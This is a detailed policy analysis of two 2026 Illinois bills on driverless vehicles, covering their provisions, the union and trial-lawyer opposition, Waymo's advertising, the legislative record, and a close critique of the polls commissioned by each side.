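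Other penalties allow little discretion. A car loses its permit if it operates outside its approved domain, which includes weather conditions. A company could therefore lose a permit if a car not approved for snow kept driving through an unexpected shower, even to reach a safe place to stop. A company that operates any vehicle without a valid permit loses all its permits and cannot get a new one for at least 18 months, so one paperwork error could close an entire service. The bill does not mention a right to a hearing, which Representative Brad Stephens's 2025 proposal expressly gave companies.

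### What companies would have to publish

Section 35 would fill much of the gap in the Pilot Project Act's data. Each company would keep a public web page, updated twice a month, listing every permitted vehicle with its picture, software version, approved domain, crashes, other incidents and odometer readings. Anyone could divide crashes by miles driven to get a crash rate for each car or the whole fleet.

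The company must also publish an incident report within five days whenever a person, in the car or elsewhere, intervenes and disengages the driving system, or the car goes into a minimal risk condition. This would miss most remote assistance as companies describe it, in which staff only advise the car while the driving system stays engaged.

The bill requires a separate report on each crash within five days. It defines a crash to include "any physical contact" with another vehicle, a person, a mammal or a reptile, whether or not it causes damage. This would cover cases like Kit Kat, the San Francisco cat that a Waymo car killed in October 2025. Taken literally, it would also cover a passenger touching the door handle, which is surely not the intent. A narrower definition would keep serious crashes from getting lost among trivial reports.

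For each crash, the company must post all its camera footage from 15 minutes before until 30 minutes after, together with a video rendering of what the sensors did and did not detect. An injured person or the owner of damaged property gets both kinds of video from an hour before the crash until an hour after, with a sworn statement that nobody has manipulated them. That could be very valuable to someone who would otherwise have to sue to see the evidence. But section 35 sets no deadline for handing over or posting the videos.

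The company must blur or redact identifying features in what it publishes. Existing privacy laws continue to apply, so the Development Act has no equivalent of the immunity from biometric privacy suits in Buckner's bill. Section 40 also forbids companies to share evaluation data with anyone, or to open their camera feeds to police or federal agencies, except for what section 35 requires them to publish. It makes no exception for search warrants or for the crash reports that federal regulators already require. Federal law would prevail over the second restriction, but a careful drafter would have included both exceptions.

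Like the Pilot Project Act, the Development Act would not collect figures on passenger numbers, traffic congestion or lost jobs.

### The two bills compared

| | Pilot Project Act | Development Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Department of Transportation | Secretary of State, if the review committee recommends approval |
| How fast | 10 days | 60 days for the committee, no deadline for the test or permit |
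| On what proof | The company's certification | A state driving test and the company's written statement |
| Insurance | $1 million per incident | $3 million per injury and $6 million overall, plus $1 million and $2 million for property damage |
| Local rules | None on autonomous vehicles | City taxi, livery and rideshare ordinances apply |
| Public data | No provision | Mileage, crashes, incidents and video |
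| Role of labor | No provision | Two of eleven committee seats |

The insurance figures would partly address the trial lawyers' complaint about Buckner's bill. The text doesn't specify whether "overall" means per crash or over the life of a policy, which could matter a great deal to the last person to file a claim. It requires an insurance policy and, unlike the Pilot Project Act, does not mention self-insurance.

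The Development Act gives cities less regulatory power than ABATE's release suggested. ABATE wrote that cities could restrict driverless taxis in response to complaints and safety problems. Under the bill, complaints go to the state committee, and cities can apply only their ordinances for taxis, liveries and rideshare services. Under section 45, the Act "exclusively governs" the pilot projects. A court would probably let the taxi ordinances stand, since section 10 names them, but other local rules would be open to challenge. The bill also does not explain how a driverless car could comply with Chicago's requirement that taxi drivers hold a chauffeur's license.

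Industry objections to Kelly's bill are hard to find on the public record. In April, Waymo's spokesperson answered Abou-Rizk's questions about safety and winter weather, but the article has no comment from the company on the Development Act. Companies may have seen little need to fight the bill in public, since it has moved no further than Buckner's. All three House bills were scheduled for the same 27 March hearing, which was canceled. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3308* (2026), the official record of the Senate version, shows that the bill went back to the Committee on Assignments on 24 April and gained a co-sponsor, Senator Mark Walker, in May.

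The strongest objection would probably be that requiring a separate application, review and test for every car would make a citywide service slow and expensive to build, even if it might suit a trial of ten vehicles. Supporters could fairly reply that a pilot is supposed to be small, and that Kelly's permits would let the state control the number of cars.

### Brad Stephens's 2025 proposal

Stephens, the mayor of Rosemont, also had a small pilot in mind. In late 2025 he told the Chicago Tribune that his bill would allow self-driving vehicles around O'Hare airport, in Rosemont and a couple of other suburbs, and in Springfield. He wanted to find the "potential kinks" before anyone argued that the cars would be great for Chicago.

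The proposal is House Amendment 1 to HB 2264, the earlier version of the Pilot Project Act. The amendment did not mention Rosemont or O'Hare. It covered all of Cook and Sangamon counties and let each company choose where to operate within them, so Waymo could have started in downtown Chicago. It also barred home rule cities from regulating the pilots, so Chicago could not have kept the cars near the airport. Stephens may have expected companies to begin in Rosemont, but the amendment did not require them to.

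### The bill number in the Teamsters' announcement

In their April announcement, the Teamsters identified the bill they want to defeat as "IL SB3392/HB5103". The Senate number is right, but HB 5103 is Kelly's bill, and Buckner's House bill is HB 4663. The trade publication Autonomous Vehicle International repeated the error.

Illinois legislators sometimes replace a bill's entire text by amendment while keeping its number, as Stephens tried to do with HB 2264, but they had not done so with HB 5103. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 5103* (2026) lists no amendment, and its last entry is the return to the Rules Committee on 27 March. LegiList's *HB 5103* (2026), a bill-tracking page, also dates the latest action to 27 March.

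The Teamsters' description fits Buckner's bill. They called it the Autonomous Vehicle Pilot Project Act and objected to "untested" vehicles, a complaint that would make little sense about the Development Act, which requires a test. They did not mention that test, the review committee or the labor seats. The announcement is therefore weak evidence that the union opposes the Development Act, and it does not show that the union supports it.

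Pasquale Gianni, the Illinois Teamsters' director of government affairs, told the Tribune in late 2025 that the union could support a change in the law, or stay neutral, if it won assurances such as a ban on autonomous vehicles for commercial deliveries. The Development Act contains no such ban, but it would give a union of commercial drivers one of eleven votes on whether a delivery vehicle gets a permit.

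## The union campaign and the bill's course through the legislature

The campaign against the Pilot Project Act grew out of an earlier one to save Chicago's buses and trains. In December 2024 the Illinois AFL-CIO, the state's main federation of unions, and the Chicago Federation of Labor launched the alliance to find new money for the region's transit agencies, which were about to run $730 million short. Southwest Regional Publishing, a local newspaper publisher, reported that the Chicago Transit Authority (CTA), the Metra commuter railroad and the Pace suburban buses could face major layoffs, station closures and the loss of whole routes in 2026. The alliance's launch announcement did not mention driverless cars.

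Many of the founding locals represent people who do not drive for a living, such as carpenters, painters, boilermakers and train dispatchers, but the parent unions on the list include the Teamsters, the Amalgamated Transit Union (ATU), the machinists, the Operating Engineers and the SEIU. Officials from all five spoke publicly about robotaxis in 2026, but not all asked for the same thing.

### The transit campaign

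The Teamsters were in the alliance almost from the start. In February 2025 they endorsed United We Move, a transit bill that the alliance backed. Their statement said the alliance included every Illinois Teamsters affiliate with members at the region's transit agencies. The bill promised stronger safety measures and better coordination but would have kept the CTA, Metra and Pace separate. The Teamsters thought merging them would bring "dysfunction, unnecessary rigmarole, and worse service".

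The spring 2025 session ended without a transit deal. Legislators passed one, SB 2111, in the autumn veto session, which ended in the early hours of 31 October, according to the *2025 Illinois General Assembly Veto Session Report* (2025). The transit workers' union ATU put the funding at $1.5 billion in *A Huge Win for Public Transit in Illinois* and wrote that the shortfall could have cut service by up to 40%. The law also replaced the Regional Transportation Authority with the Northern Illinois Transit Authority (NITA), an umbrella agency over the CTA, Metra and Pace.

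The alliance has since described this as its "success in saving Illinois' public transit system". It is hard to say how much credit it deserves. ATU mostly credited its own locals, and legislators already had a strong reason to act because the cuts would have hit their constituents. Still, the unions got the money and avoided the merger. They had also seen a bill that failed in May pass on the last night of the veto session, which helps explain what they did the following April.

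### Two months in the House

Buckner filed HB 4663 on 28 January 2026. Hoodline's *Waymo Robotaxi Showdown In Springfield Could Put Illinois On Auto-Pilot* (2026), an AI-assisted news page dated 3 February, described trial lawyers, unions and safety advocates as worried about what happens "when something goes very wrong". Six days later, Ronnie Gonzalez of the machinists' union appeared with Buckner on WTTW and warned that robotaxis would displace rideshare drivers, draw passengers from public transit and send money out of the state. Buckner replied that the state should not leave workers out, and said he supported a bill to let rideshare drivers unionize.

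Waymo confirmed on 25 February that it was mapping Chicago. Buckner welcomed the company, telling Axios that the city was "leading the future of mobility". The city government was more guarded, promising "constructive dialogue" with Springfield and an "equitable path forward" in a statement quoted by the news site GovTech.

The Teamsters responded to the mapping on 3 March by publicly calling on legislators to oppose the bill. Their release carried a graphic with the slogan "Driverless Doesn't Vote We Do". Every seat in the Illinois House was up for election that year. Tom Stiede, the president of Joint Council 25, said companies were rushing the vehicles onto the streets without considering "the millions of workers they could displace". The Teamsters also cited a poll and a series of incidents involving Waymo's cars, including one in which a car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass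 shooting. The release misnumbered the House bill as HB 5103, as did the April announcement.

The bill stayed in the Rules Committee for three weeks after that call. The Illinois General Assembly's record shows that it went to the House committee on vehicles and safety on 24 March. On 25 March Representative Robyn Gabel, the House majority leader, filed a motion to suspend Rule 21, which requires advance notice of committee hearings, and the House agreed by 75 votes to 37. Representative Jeff Keicher, a Republican, joined as a chief co-sponsor on 26 March. The committee had scheduled a hearing for 8 a.m. on 27 March but did not hold it. The bill returned to the Rules Committee that day under Rule 19(a), the rule for bills that miss a deadline.

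The 75–37 vote is the only recorded vote connected with the bill, but it is probably a poor measure of support for driverless cars because members were voting on how much notice the public should get. The result was also close to the party split in the House, which had 78 Democrats and 40 Republicans. House leaders often waive the notice rule when a deadline is near, and minority members often vote against the waiver.

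The motion shows that the Democratic leadership was willing to let the committee hear the bill three weeks after the Teamsters came out against it. It is less clear what happened between the vote on 25 March and the morning of 27 March, because the record doesn't give a reason for the cancellation or name the person who ordered it. Buckner may have asked for more time, the committee's chair may have found too few votes, or the chair may have decided that a subject with three competing House bills needed more than one morning.

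### The press conference and lobby day of 14 April

The joint announcement came 18 days after the bill missed its deadline. The unions held a noon press conference in Springfield as well as a lobby day, when members visit legislators. The alliance's advisory, reprinted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), listed five speakers: Stiede; Rashonda Hudson and Chris Duncan, members of Teamsters Local 727; Tim Drea, president of the Illinois AFL-CIO; and Keith Hill, president of ATU Local 241, which represents CTA bus workers.

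Opponents argued mainly that autonomous vehicles would eliminate jobs. Duncan, who drives for Keurig Dr Pepper, asked whether lawmakers would protect "good, family-sustaining jobs" or replace workers with machines. Drea argued that lost wages would reduce state and local tax revenue and therefore school funding, though he admitted to The Center Square that he was "not really sure" how many jobs would be lost. Hill said that an autonomous vehicle "in any form takes away a job" and asked who would buy companies' goods if workers had no money. He told Waymo to keep its experiments on the West Coast.

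Hill's fear for bus drivers has some basis, since the bill is not limited to cars. But state authorization alone would not let a company run driverless buses on CTA routes. The CTA would have to choose to use them, and its unions would bargain over that choice.

The announcement describes the bill less accurately. The Teamsters called the bill a "Big Tech handout", but it gives companies permission to operate and protection from some privacy lawsuits, not a subsidy. They also wrote that companies could release the vehicles onto Illinois roads "within the next three years", which understates their own case because the bill would let a company start within weeks.

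The Teamsters already belonged to the alliance, which makes "partnership" an odd word for the arrangement, and they had publicly opposed the bill for six weeks. What was new was that the alliance made the bill its "second initiative" after transit funding. This put the head of the state AFL-CIO and the president of the largest CTA bus local on the same platform as the Teamsters, and turned one union's complaint into something closer to a position of the labor movement. How much else the arrangement added is unclear, because the announcement gives no budget, staff or list of the unions that had agreed to take part.

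The Teamsters started their campaign just after the House bill missed a deadline, but the Senate version was still alive and the House could still have revived its own. Waymo hadn't given up, and its "safer rides" advertisement was running on Capitol Fax, a news site about Illinois politics, on the day of the press conference.

### From April to the end of the spring session

"We are still in the negotiation phase," Buckner told Abou-Rizk, whose article appeared a week before the press conference. He said he wanted a version of the bill "that works for everybody". On 23 April, Axios' *What Chicago riders can expect from driverless Waymos* (2026) reported that the bill would require the cars to meet safety benchmarks over three years. The bill's text sets no such benchmarks, so either the report was wrong or Buckner was describing terms he hoped to add.

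The Senate version, SB 3392, went back to the Committee on Assignments on 15 May. Neither chamber then had an active version of the bill two weeks before the session was due to end, though leaders could still have revived one.

Legislators had plenty of other work at the end of the session. According to Government Strategies' *2026 End-Of-Session Recap* (2026), they approved a $55.9 billion budget in the early hours of 1 June and were still amending parts of the package after 2 a.m. The House and Senate had also seldom been in Springfield at the same time that spring, which, according to the recap, made it harder to negotiate between them. Even a bill to keep the Chicago Bears in the state ran out of time. The Senate passed it at 3 a.m., but the House adjourned without a vote, according to Axios' *Illinois lawmakers pass budget but fail to reach Bears stadium deal* (2026). The legislature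 would not meet again until November unless Governor JB Pritzker called a special session.

### Buckner's letter to the transit agency

On 28 June the Chicago Tribune's editorial board backed the bill, urging Springfield to approve Waymo's service "as soon as possible" and suggesting that some legislators did not yet know how many lives quick action might save.

Buckner, meanwhile, wrote to NITA's chair, Tom Kotarac, asking the agency to prepare a "Regional Autonomous Mobility Integration Framework", a plan for combining robotaxis with trains and buses. He said the car should cover "the mile the train cannot" and leave to the train the twenty miles it already does better. Citizen Newspaper Group's *Buckner Calls on NITA to Make Autonomous Vehicles Part of Regional Transit* (2026) reported on 2 October that the letter proposed that NITA study trips to and from stations, service in neglected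 neighborhoods, travel for older and disabled people, and gaps in late-night service.

He also asked that NITA create a point of coordination among itself, the Illinois Department of Transportation, the CTA, Metra, Pace and the robotaxi companies, and begin identifying places for pilots. NITA would also study shared trip planning and payment, rider privacy, data sharing, station layouts, effects on workers, and whether robotaxis would take passengers from public transit.

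The last two subjects matter most for the dispute with the unions. The Pilot Project Act does not require anyone to study jobs or transit ridership, so a NITA study could fill a gap in Buckner's bill. It might also reassure transit workers, who had campaigned for the law that created NITA. The agency already has a legal duty to study new transportation technology and could begin without waiting for HB 4663. But a letter cannot require NITA to do the study or companies to supply data. Buckner could have required the study in the bill itself.

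The letter did not win over the unions that organize rideshare drivers. Three weeks later, SEIU Local 1 was still complaining that it had been left out. In November, Genie Kastrup of the App Drivers Union told Shepherd that drivers were "not labor costs to be automated away".

### The veto session and the bills' present status

The bill's next opportunity was the veto session, which ran from 17 to 19 November and from 1 to 3 December. On 25 November, Crawford, Wheeler and Gorner (2026) noted in *State Week* that legislators still had several items to settle in the last three days.

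Neither version of the bill passed, and there is no sign that either left the committee where it had stalled. Miller's summary of the final day does not mention driverless cars. On 2 December, the day before the end, a paid advertisement still asked readers to tell legislators that "now is the time to bring Waymo to Illinois".

The stadium bill had also failed by June, although it had passed the Senate and so got further than the driverless car bill. By December the sides had reached an agreement on the stadium bill, and both chambers approved it. The driverless car bill returned in the same session with its original text and no public sign of a deal with labor, the trial lawyers or Chicago. Buckner could still try again in early January.

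### Waymo's part in the campaign for the bill

Opponents and journalists routinely call the bill "Waymo-backed". The description is fair, though the evidence is mostly indirect. In February, Waymo told WTTW that its technology could make Illinois roads safer and transportation more accessible. In November, it told Shepherd that it wanted "appropriate regulation" that would let it invest in local jobs, but it did not name the Pilot Project Act in either statement.

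The advertising is better evidence. In a notice on Capitol Fax on 2 November, Waymo invited readers to "help bring Waymo to Illinois" and linked to a page for contacting legislators. The site ran the same notice on 24 November, between the two parts of the veto session. The second posting's web address ended in 32, a number that publishing software usually adds when a headline repeats, so Capitol Fax had probably run the notice about that many times. A label in the notice's link refers to the veto session in the last quarter of 2025. Waymo therefore seems to have prepared the campaign before Buckner filed HB 4663 and then reused it for his bill.

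Waymo changed its approach for the last week of the session. Capitol Fax's *From the Chicago Tribune Editorial Board* (2026) is marked on the site as a paid advertisement, though its headline makes it look like a newspaper editorial. It quotes the Tribune's June editorial, including a passage that repeats Waymo's crash figures. Attributing the figures to the Tribune makes them look more independent than they are, although the passage makes clear that they are the company's claims.

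None of these advertisements names a bill. The Development Act would in principle also bring Waymo to Illinois, but it requires a separate application and driving test for every car, which a company spending money to get legislation passed quickly is unlikely to want. Waymo therefore probably supports Buckner's bill, though it may not agree with every clause.

Illinois requires companies that lobby to register with the Secretary of State and report what they spend on officials. Those filings can identify the people who work for Waymo in Springfield. Tim Cavanagh, the trial lawyers' president, also alleges that a technology company wrote the bill, which the filings can't confirm or refute.

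The bill's history is consistent with Cavanagh's claim. Stephens and Buckner belong to opposite parties but filed similar versions a year apart, and an outside author could have given the text to both. But Buckner's staff could just as easily have started from Stephens's public amendment, which is ordinary practice. Companies, unions and motorcyclists' groups often supply draft bills. Josh Witkowski of ABATE, a motorcyclists' group, told WTTW that it had worked with sponsors to introduce "our own version". The trial lawyers' allegation would matter more if Buckner had let a company reject changes, but there is no evidence of that.

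Waymo's claim to be having "productive conversations" with organized labor is also hard to check because the company did not name a union. The unions that have spoken publicly give a different account. But the alliance alone has more than 30 locals, some of whose members might build charging stations or repair the cars. Waymo could be talking to some of those locals even if it has not invited the drivers' unions to talks. Its statement would then be true but would reveal little about the people whose jobs are most at risk.

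### What the opponents want

The Teamsters were trying to "kill" the bill, as headlines said, but that description fits some of their allies poorly. The Center Square reported after the April press conference that union leaders did not all oppose the technology outright and wanted a part in regulating it. Even Drea, who stood beside Stiede, said that "technology is fine" if guardrails keep "the human component" present.

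| | What they have asked for | Could an amended bill satisfy them? |
|---|---|---|
| Teamsters Joint Council 25 | Defeat of the Pilot Project Act | Possibly, with a ban on driverless commercial deliveries |
| ATU Local 241 | No driverless vehicles in Illinois | Probably not |
| Illinois AFL-CIO | Protection for workers | Yes |
| Machinists' union | A say in the terms, retraining and gradual replacement | Yes |
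| SEIU Local 1 | One driverless car for each driver who leaves the app | Yes, but it would greatly slow expansion |
| Operating Engineers Local 150 | Attention to automation across the economy | Unclear |
| Alderman Daniel La Spata | Hearings and local control for Chicago | Yes, by changing section 50 |

In February, Gonzalez suggested that responsible terms might include transition programs and education for drivers, and a "one for one" rule under which a driverless car could replace a driver who retired or otherwise left the trade. SEIU Local 1 made almost the same proposal in October. The two unions work together to organize rideshare drivers, so this is probably their common bargaining position.

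SEIU estimates that each driverless car replaces four human drivers because it can work around the clock. If that is right, a rule that admits one car for each departing driver could add much more ride service than was lost, and the remaining drivers would face more competition for passengers. A company would object to such a demanding condition because the size of its fleet would depend on how many people quit Uber and Lyft. Neither union has explained who would count the departures. Many people drive only occasionally or use both apps, and it is not obvious when they have left.

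Marc Poulos of Operating Engineers Local 150 has a broader worry, which a bill about road vehicles could not fully address. He told Abou-Rizk that legislators should think "on a bigger scale than just driverless taxis" because automation could affect whole industries, including his members' work with heavy machinery.

These differences give Buckner room to negotiate. He could offer the machinists and SEIU a transition program, restore some of Chicago's powers and exclude trucks from the pilot. That might satisfy several opponents and weaken the coalition, though ATU Local 241 would probably still object to any driverless vehicle. Excluding trucks would also remove much of the Teamsters' direct interest in the bill. It would have little effect on Waymo, whose plans for Chicago concern passengers, but it would disappoint companies such as Aurora that develop driverless trucks.

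### Did the unions stop the bill?

The April partnership cannot have caused the House bill to miss its deadline on 27 March, because the hearing was cancelled before the alliance announced its campaign at a press conference. Earlier union pressure could have caused it. The machinists had raised their concerns by 9 February and the Teamsters by 3 March, and either union may have lobbied privately before then. Unions are a major force in the Democratic Party, which controls both chambers, and a sponsor who describes himself as pro-labor has good reason to avoid a hearing attended by many angry drivers.

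However, the leadership set the bill's hearing date after the Teamsters' public call. If the union already had enough influence to stop the bill, leaving it in the Rules Committee would have been simpler. Opposition may have grown during those last few days, when a hearing suddenly became likely, but nobody involved has said so publicly.

The stricter House bills, which the committee had scheduled for the same canceled hearing, also failed to advance, even though they gave unions two committee seats and required far more insurance. If union or trial lawyer opposition to Buckner's bill were the whole explanation, the committee could have gone ahead with Kelly's alternative. A general reluctance to take up driverless cars that week fits the evidence better.

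The trial lawyers had objected since at least early February, and Buckner was trying to resolve their complaint about insurance, among other issues. Their influence cannot be separated from the unions', because both groups wanted changes that the sponsor had not yet made, and either could have persuaded a committee member that the bill was not ready.

The bill also had to compete for legislators' time. Stephens told Abou-Rizk that it faced "a challenging two-and-a-half months with a lot of other issues", probably in mid-March, judging by the time left in the session. By then members had filed more than 5,000 House bills over the two-year term. Capitol News Illinois' *Detention centers, exoneree restitution, foster care protections among final bills to pass* counted nearly 400 bills that cleared both chambers during the 2026 session. Even a bill without union opposition would have been more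 likely to fail than to pass.

But the crowded calendar is only part of the explanation. More than 150 of those 400 bills moved in the final week, so leaders could make time for measures they wanted, and they were more likely to do so for a bill whose supporters had settled their differences. Buckner was still negotiating in April, and in October he told Malevska that a lot of work remained.

Driverless car bills were already failing in Illinois in 2025 without a broad union campaign against them, which is another reason to be cautious about crediting the coalition. GovTech reported that several bills that year "went nowhere". One was Stephens's version of the pilot, which returned to the Rules Committee a year before the alliance took up the issue. The Teamsters may have opposed those bills too, but the alliance was busy with transit funding.

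The partnership more plausibly influenced what happened after 14 April. SB 3392 remained technically pending for another month, and both versions could have returned in the veto session. During that time the sponsor spoke more about labor, promised to include workers' concerns and asked NITA to study the effects on jobs. In October Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias took up the unions' concern for workers. These events are consistent with the campaign having made the bill politically harder to support. But Buckner had already been talking about labor in February, and SEIU, whose complaints drew much of the attention in October, had its own aims for rideshare drivers.

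Union opposition was probably one of the main reasons Buckner could not reach an agreement, and the lack of an agreement is the most likely reason the bill stalled. The alliance's announcement came too late to explain the first setback, but it may have helped prevent a revival. Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle bills* credited the Teamsters with helping to defeat bills in six other states but described the union as still opposing the one in Illinois. Neither chamber has voted on the bill itself, so it is unknown how many legislators the unions have persuaded.

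## What the Illinois polls on driverless vehicles show

Two opponents of the Pilot Project Act, the Teamsters and the motorcyclists' group ABATE of Illinois, commissioned polls in January 2026, shortly before Buckner filed the House bill. In both, more people opposed driverless vehicles than supported them, and independent national surveys had similar results. But the Teamsters' best-known figures come from only half of their sample, and more than half of ABATE's respondents live in two counties near St. Louis. Neither group reported what respondents thought of a limited pilot.

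### The Teamsters' poll

Impact Research, a firm that polls mostly for Democrats, surveyed 600 likely Illinois voters through an online panel of people who had signed up to take surveys. Miller published the union's summary on 19 February alongside ABATE's. Almost two-thirds of those surveyed opposed allowing any driverless vehicles on the state's roads, and 78% opposed driverless heavy trucks. A majority said their biggest concern was that the vehicles would put lives at risk. The union repeated these findings in its March release.

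A spreadsheet of detailed results, *IL Statewide Autonomous Car* (2026), dates the interviews to 6–9 January. It does not name Impact Research, but it almost certainly reports the same poll, because the sample size and both percentages match. Of the respondents, 52% recalled voting for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 40% for Donald Trump, fairly close to the Illinois result of about 54% to 44%.

The pollster asked half the sample whether they favored or opposed "allowing driverless vehicles on Illinois roads". The other half got the same question about "fully autonomous vehicles".

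| | "Driverless" | "Fully autonomous" | Whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly favor | 7% | 10% | 9% |
| Somewhat favor | 22% | 25% | 23% |
| Somewhat oppose | 26% | 25% | 26% |
| Strongly oppose | 38% | 29% | 34% |
| Don't know | 7% | 11% | 9% |

The union's "almost two-thirds" is the 64% who opposed "driverless" vehicles. Opposition was 54% when the wording was "fully autonomous" and 59% across the whole sample. For heavy trucks, the corresponding figures were 78%, 69% and 73%. Testing two wordings is good practice, but the union publicized only the result from the wording that produced more opposition. It could have made nearly the same point with the combined figures.

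Nearly all of the difference between the two wordings came from Democrats and women. Among Democrats, 69% opposed "driverless" vehicles and 51% opposed "fully autonomous" ones. Among Republicans, the figures were 57% and 58%. Perhaps "driverless" reminds some people of the missing worker. Only about 150 Democrats were asked each version, though, so another poll would have to confirm the pattern.

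Opinions about driverless cars were fairly soft, with 58% of the sample either having no view or only somewhat favoring or opposing them. Opinions about driverless trucks were firmer, with 56% strongly opposed and only 37% holding a mild view or none. About one voter in nine favored driverless vehicles in general but opposed driverless trucks. Buckner might therefore gain some public support, and lose little, by taking trucks out of the bill.

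| | Respondents | Favor | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 296 | 32% | 60% |
| Republicans | 235 | 32% | 57% |
| Chicago | 123 | 35% | 56% |
| Suburban Cook County | 136 | 32% | 57% |
| Collar counties (around Cook) | 139 | 28% | 63% |
| Downstate | 186 | 33% | 60% |
| Age 18–34 | 114 | 45% | 48% |
| Age 35–49 | 144 | 46% | 47% |
| Age 50–64 | 162 | 27% | 59% |
| Age 65 and over | 180 | 18% | 75% |

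These figures combine both wordings. Party made almost no difference, and too few people were polled in each region for the small regional gaps to mean much. The Cook County rows matter most for Waymo, which in April had not announced plans for robotaxis in any other Illinois county, according to Capitol News Illinois. Voters under 50 were almost evenly divided, while three-quarters of those 65 and over were opposed. Men opposed the vehicles by 50% to 43%, and women by 67% to 23%.

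The union's summary of voters' biggest concern is misleading because Impact Research asked about heavy trucks, but the union presented the answers as concerns about driverless vehicles in general. Respondents answered in their own words and could give more than one reason. Safety or accidents came up in 59% of answers and malfunctions in 34%. Only 1% mentioned job losses, the unions' main argument against the bill.

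That 1% probably understates how much people care about jobs, because a question about allowing trucks on the roads makes people think of crashes. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a national survey from May, 59% of respondents selected job loss for human drivers from a list of possible disadvantages of driverless taxis, the same share that selected technical malfunctions. People seem to accept the jobs argument readily once somebody mentions it.

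### ABATE's poll

ABATE paid for a survey of likely voters in Chicago, suburban Cook County, Madison County and St. Clair County. Cor Strategies collected 503 responses between 19 and 23 January through live and automated calls, text messages and online panels. Some 38% of respondents viewed sharing the road with driverless taxis favorably, and 50% viewed it unfavorably. Cor Strategies' summary of the results, *XLN Waymo Survey*, gives short labels such as "Driverless Taxis Road Sharing" instead of the full questions, so it is hard to judge how neutral the questions were.

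The sample heavily overrepresents Madison and St. Clair counties, which supplied 52% of the respondents but have only about 9% of the surveyed area's population. The published totals do not seem to correct for this. ABATE reported that 77% of Chicago and Cook County residents wanted a way to pull hazardous vehicles off the road, compared with 72% of all respondents. If the totals had been weighted by population, Cook would have counted for 91%, and support in the other two counties would have had to be about 20% to produce a total of 72%, which is hard to believe.

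Correcting the imbalance would probably make driverless taxis look less popular. Suburban Cook was the most hostile area, with 61% unfavorable and 25% favorable, but it made up only a fifth of the sample, compared with about 44% of the population. If opinion was the same in Chicago and the two downstate counties, weighting by population would change the overall result from 38% favorable and 50% unfavorable to roughly 34% and 53%.

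The pollster next described four safety reforms that ABATE supports, mentioned that Waymo's cars had passed more than 20 stopped school buses, and repeated the opening question. The unfavorable share rose only from 50% to 54%, but the "very unfavorable" share rose from 22% to 35%. ABATE presented this as evidence that opposition grows stronger as people learn that the reforms are not in place. However, the release does not mention telling respondents anything in the cars' favor, such as Waymo's claim that they crash less often than human drivers. The second result therefore shows how well ABATE's arguments persuade people who have not heard the other side.

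The reforms were popular. Independent testing before the cars go on the road had 66% support, and testing after a serious failure had 73%. City regulation had 58% support overall and 75% in Chicago. The pollsters don't seem to have told respondents that such rules might delay the service or make it more expensive, and the school bus example would have encouraged respondents to say yes. Even so, independent surveys suggest that the support is real. In YouGov's poll, 71% of Americans wanted more regulation of driverless cars. *America Meets the Self-Driving Car* (Batur and Pendyala, 2026), which surveyed 8,567 adults, found that 74% thought communities should have a say in how transportation uses AI, a say that the Pilot Project Act would take away from Illinois cities.

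### How much the margins of error cover

For a result near 50%, pollsters calculate the usual 95% margin of error as 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n), where n is the number of respondents. That gives 4.4 points for ABATE's 503 responses, matching the 4.37 it reported, and 4.0 points for the Teamsters' 600. Only about 300 of those 600 heard the word "driverless", so the margin on the union's headline figures is up to 5.7 points.

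The formula strictly applies to a simple random sample, in which every likely voter has the same chance of selection. People on an online panel have volunteered, and a pollster weights their answers so that the sample resembles the electorate in traits such as age and party, but weighting cannot correct for differences the pollster has not measured. For example, if people who join online panels are more comfortable with technology than other voters of the same age, the Teamsters' poll would understate opposition. ABATE's mix of methods has some of the same weakness.

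Weighting also adds to a poll's margin of error. The simple formula gives a margin of 2.9 points for YouGov's sample of 1,112 people, but YouGov reported 3.9 points after accounting for its weights. A similar adjustment would raise the Teamsters poll's margin from 4.0 points to about 5.4.

Larger samples would not remove the effects of wording or sponsorship. Replacing "driverless" with "fully autonomous" changed opposition by ten points, while chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than eight points between two random samples of 300. A sponsor also decides what to ask and which answers to put in a press release, and no formula measures the effect of those choices.

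### No result on a limited pilot

The Teamsters asked about allowing driverless vehicles on Illinois roads, with no limits on where or when. None of the findings they announced concerns a pilot program. ABATE chose the counties it polled because legislators had proposed them for testing, but the summary of its poll doesn't include a question about a pilot program either.

A fair poll question about the Pilot Project Act would include the five counties, the repeal date, the $1 million of insurance, the companies' self-certification and the end of local regulation. Some people who oppose driverless cars in general might accept a temporary trial, while some who like the technology might object to Chicago losing its power to regulate the cars. The two January polls cannot show which group is larger.

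In April the Teamsters (2026) wrote that voters "overwhelmingly oppose fully driverless cars and trucks". This is fair for trucks but too strong for cars, since 59% of voters opposed driverless cars and only about a third of voters opposed them strongly. The union also reported no finding on whether the issue would affect how people vote. A legislator could reasonably believe that most constituents dislike robotaxis and still doubt that many would choose a candidate based on the issue.

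### Independent and industry polls

YouGov asked Americans whether they would support or oppose allowing driverless taxis in their own city or town. 31% supported it, 51% opposed it and 18% were not sure, which is close to ABATE's opening result. Midwesterners were about as enthusiastic about driverless cars as the country as a whole. YouGov also uses a panel of volunteers, but Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) draws on a panel recruited by random sampling. In its February survey of 5,119 adults, 71% said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in one. People who don't want to ride in a driverless car may still want the state to allow them, but the result makes it unlikely that unions or online panels have created the public's doubts.

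Opinion is similar in New York City, another large, transit-dependent city with cold winters. In City & State's *Poll* (2026), 34% of 500 residents surveyed in January thought self-driving taxis should be legal and 45% thought they should be illegal. The rail and transit union SMART-TD published an earlier survey of the Chicago area in which 55% viewed driverless technology unfavorably. In that survey, 75% opposed driverless freight trucks on highways and 81% opposed them on city streets, so the Teamsters' high figure for trucks is not an outlier.

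No technology company or industry group appears to have published a poll of Illinois voters. The Chamber of Progress, a technology-industry group, commissioned a Morning Consult survey of Washington, D.C., residents. *Autonomous Vehicle Survey Findings* (2024) highlights that 58% of them believed autonomous vehicles could help fill gaps in the transit network. Buckner makes the same argument about the South Side, but people can see that benefit and still oppose the cars.

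Waymo's *Seeing is believing* has a more obvious problem. ALG Research wanted to find out whether knowledge makes people more accepting of autonomous driving, but it surveyed just over 200 Phoenix residents who already considered themselves informed about the technology and favorable to it, so the results cannot settle the question. The firm, now called Impact Research, has polled for both Waymo's side and the Teamsters. Its clients' choices of whom to survey and what to ask probably matter more than any leaning of its own.

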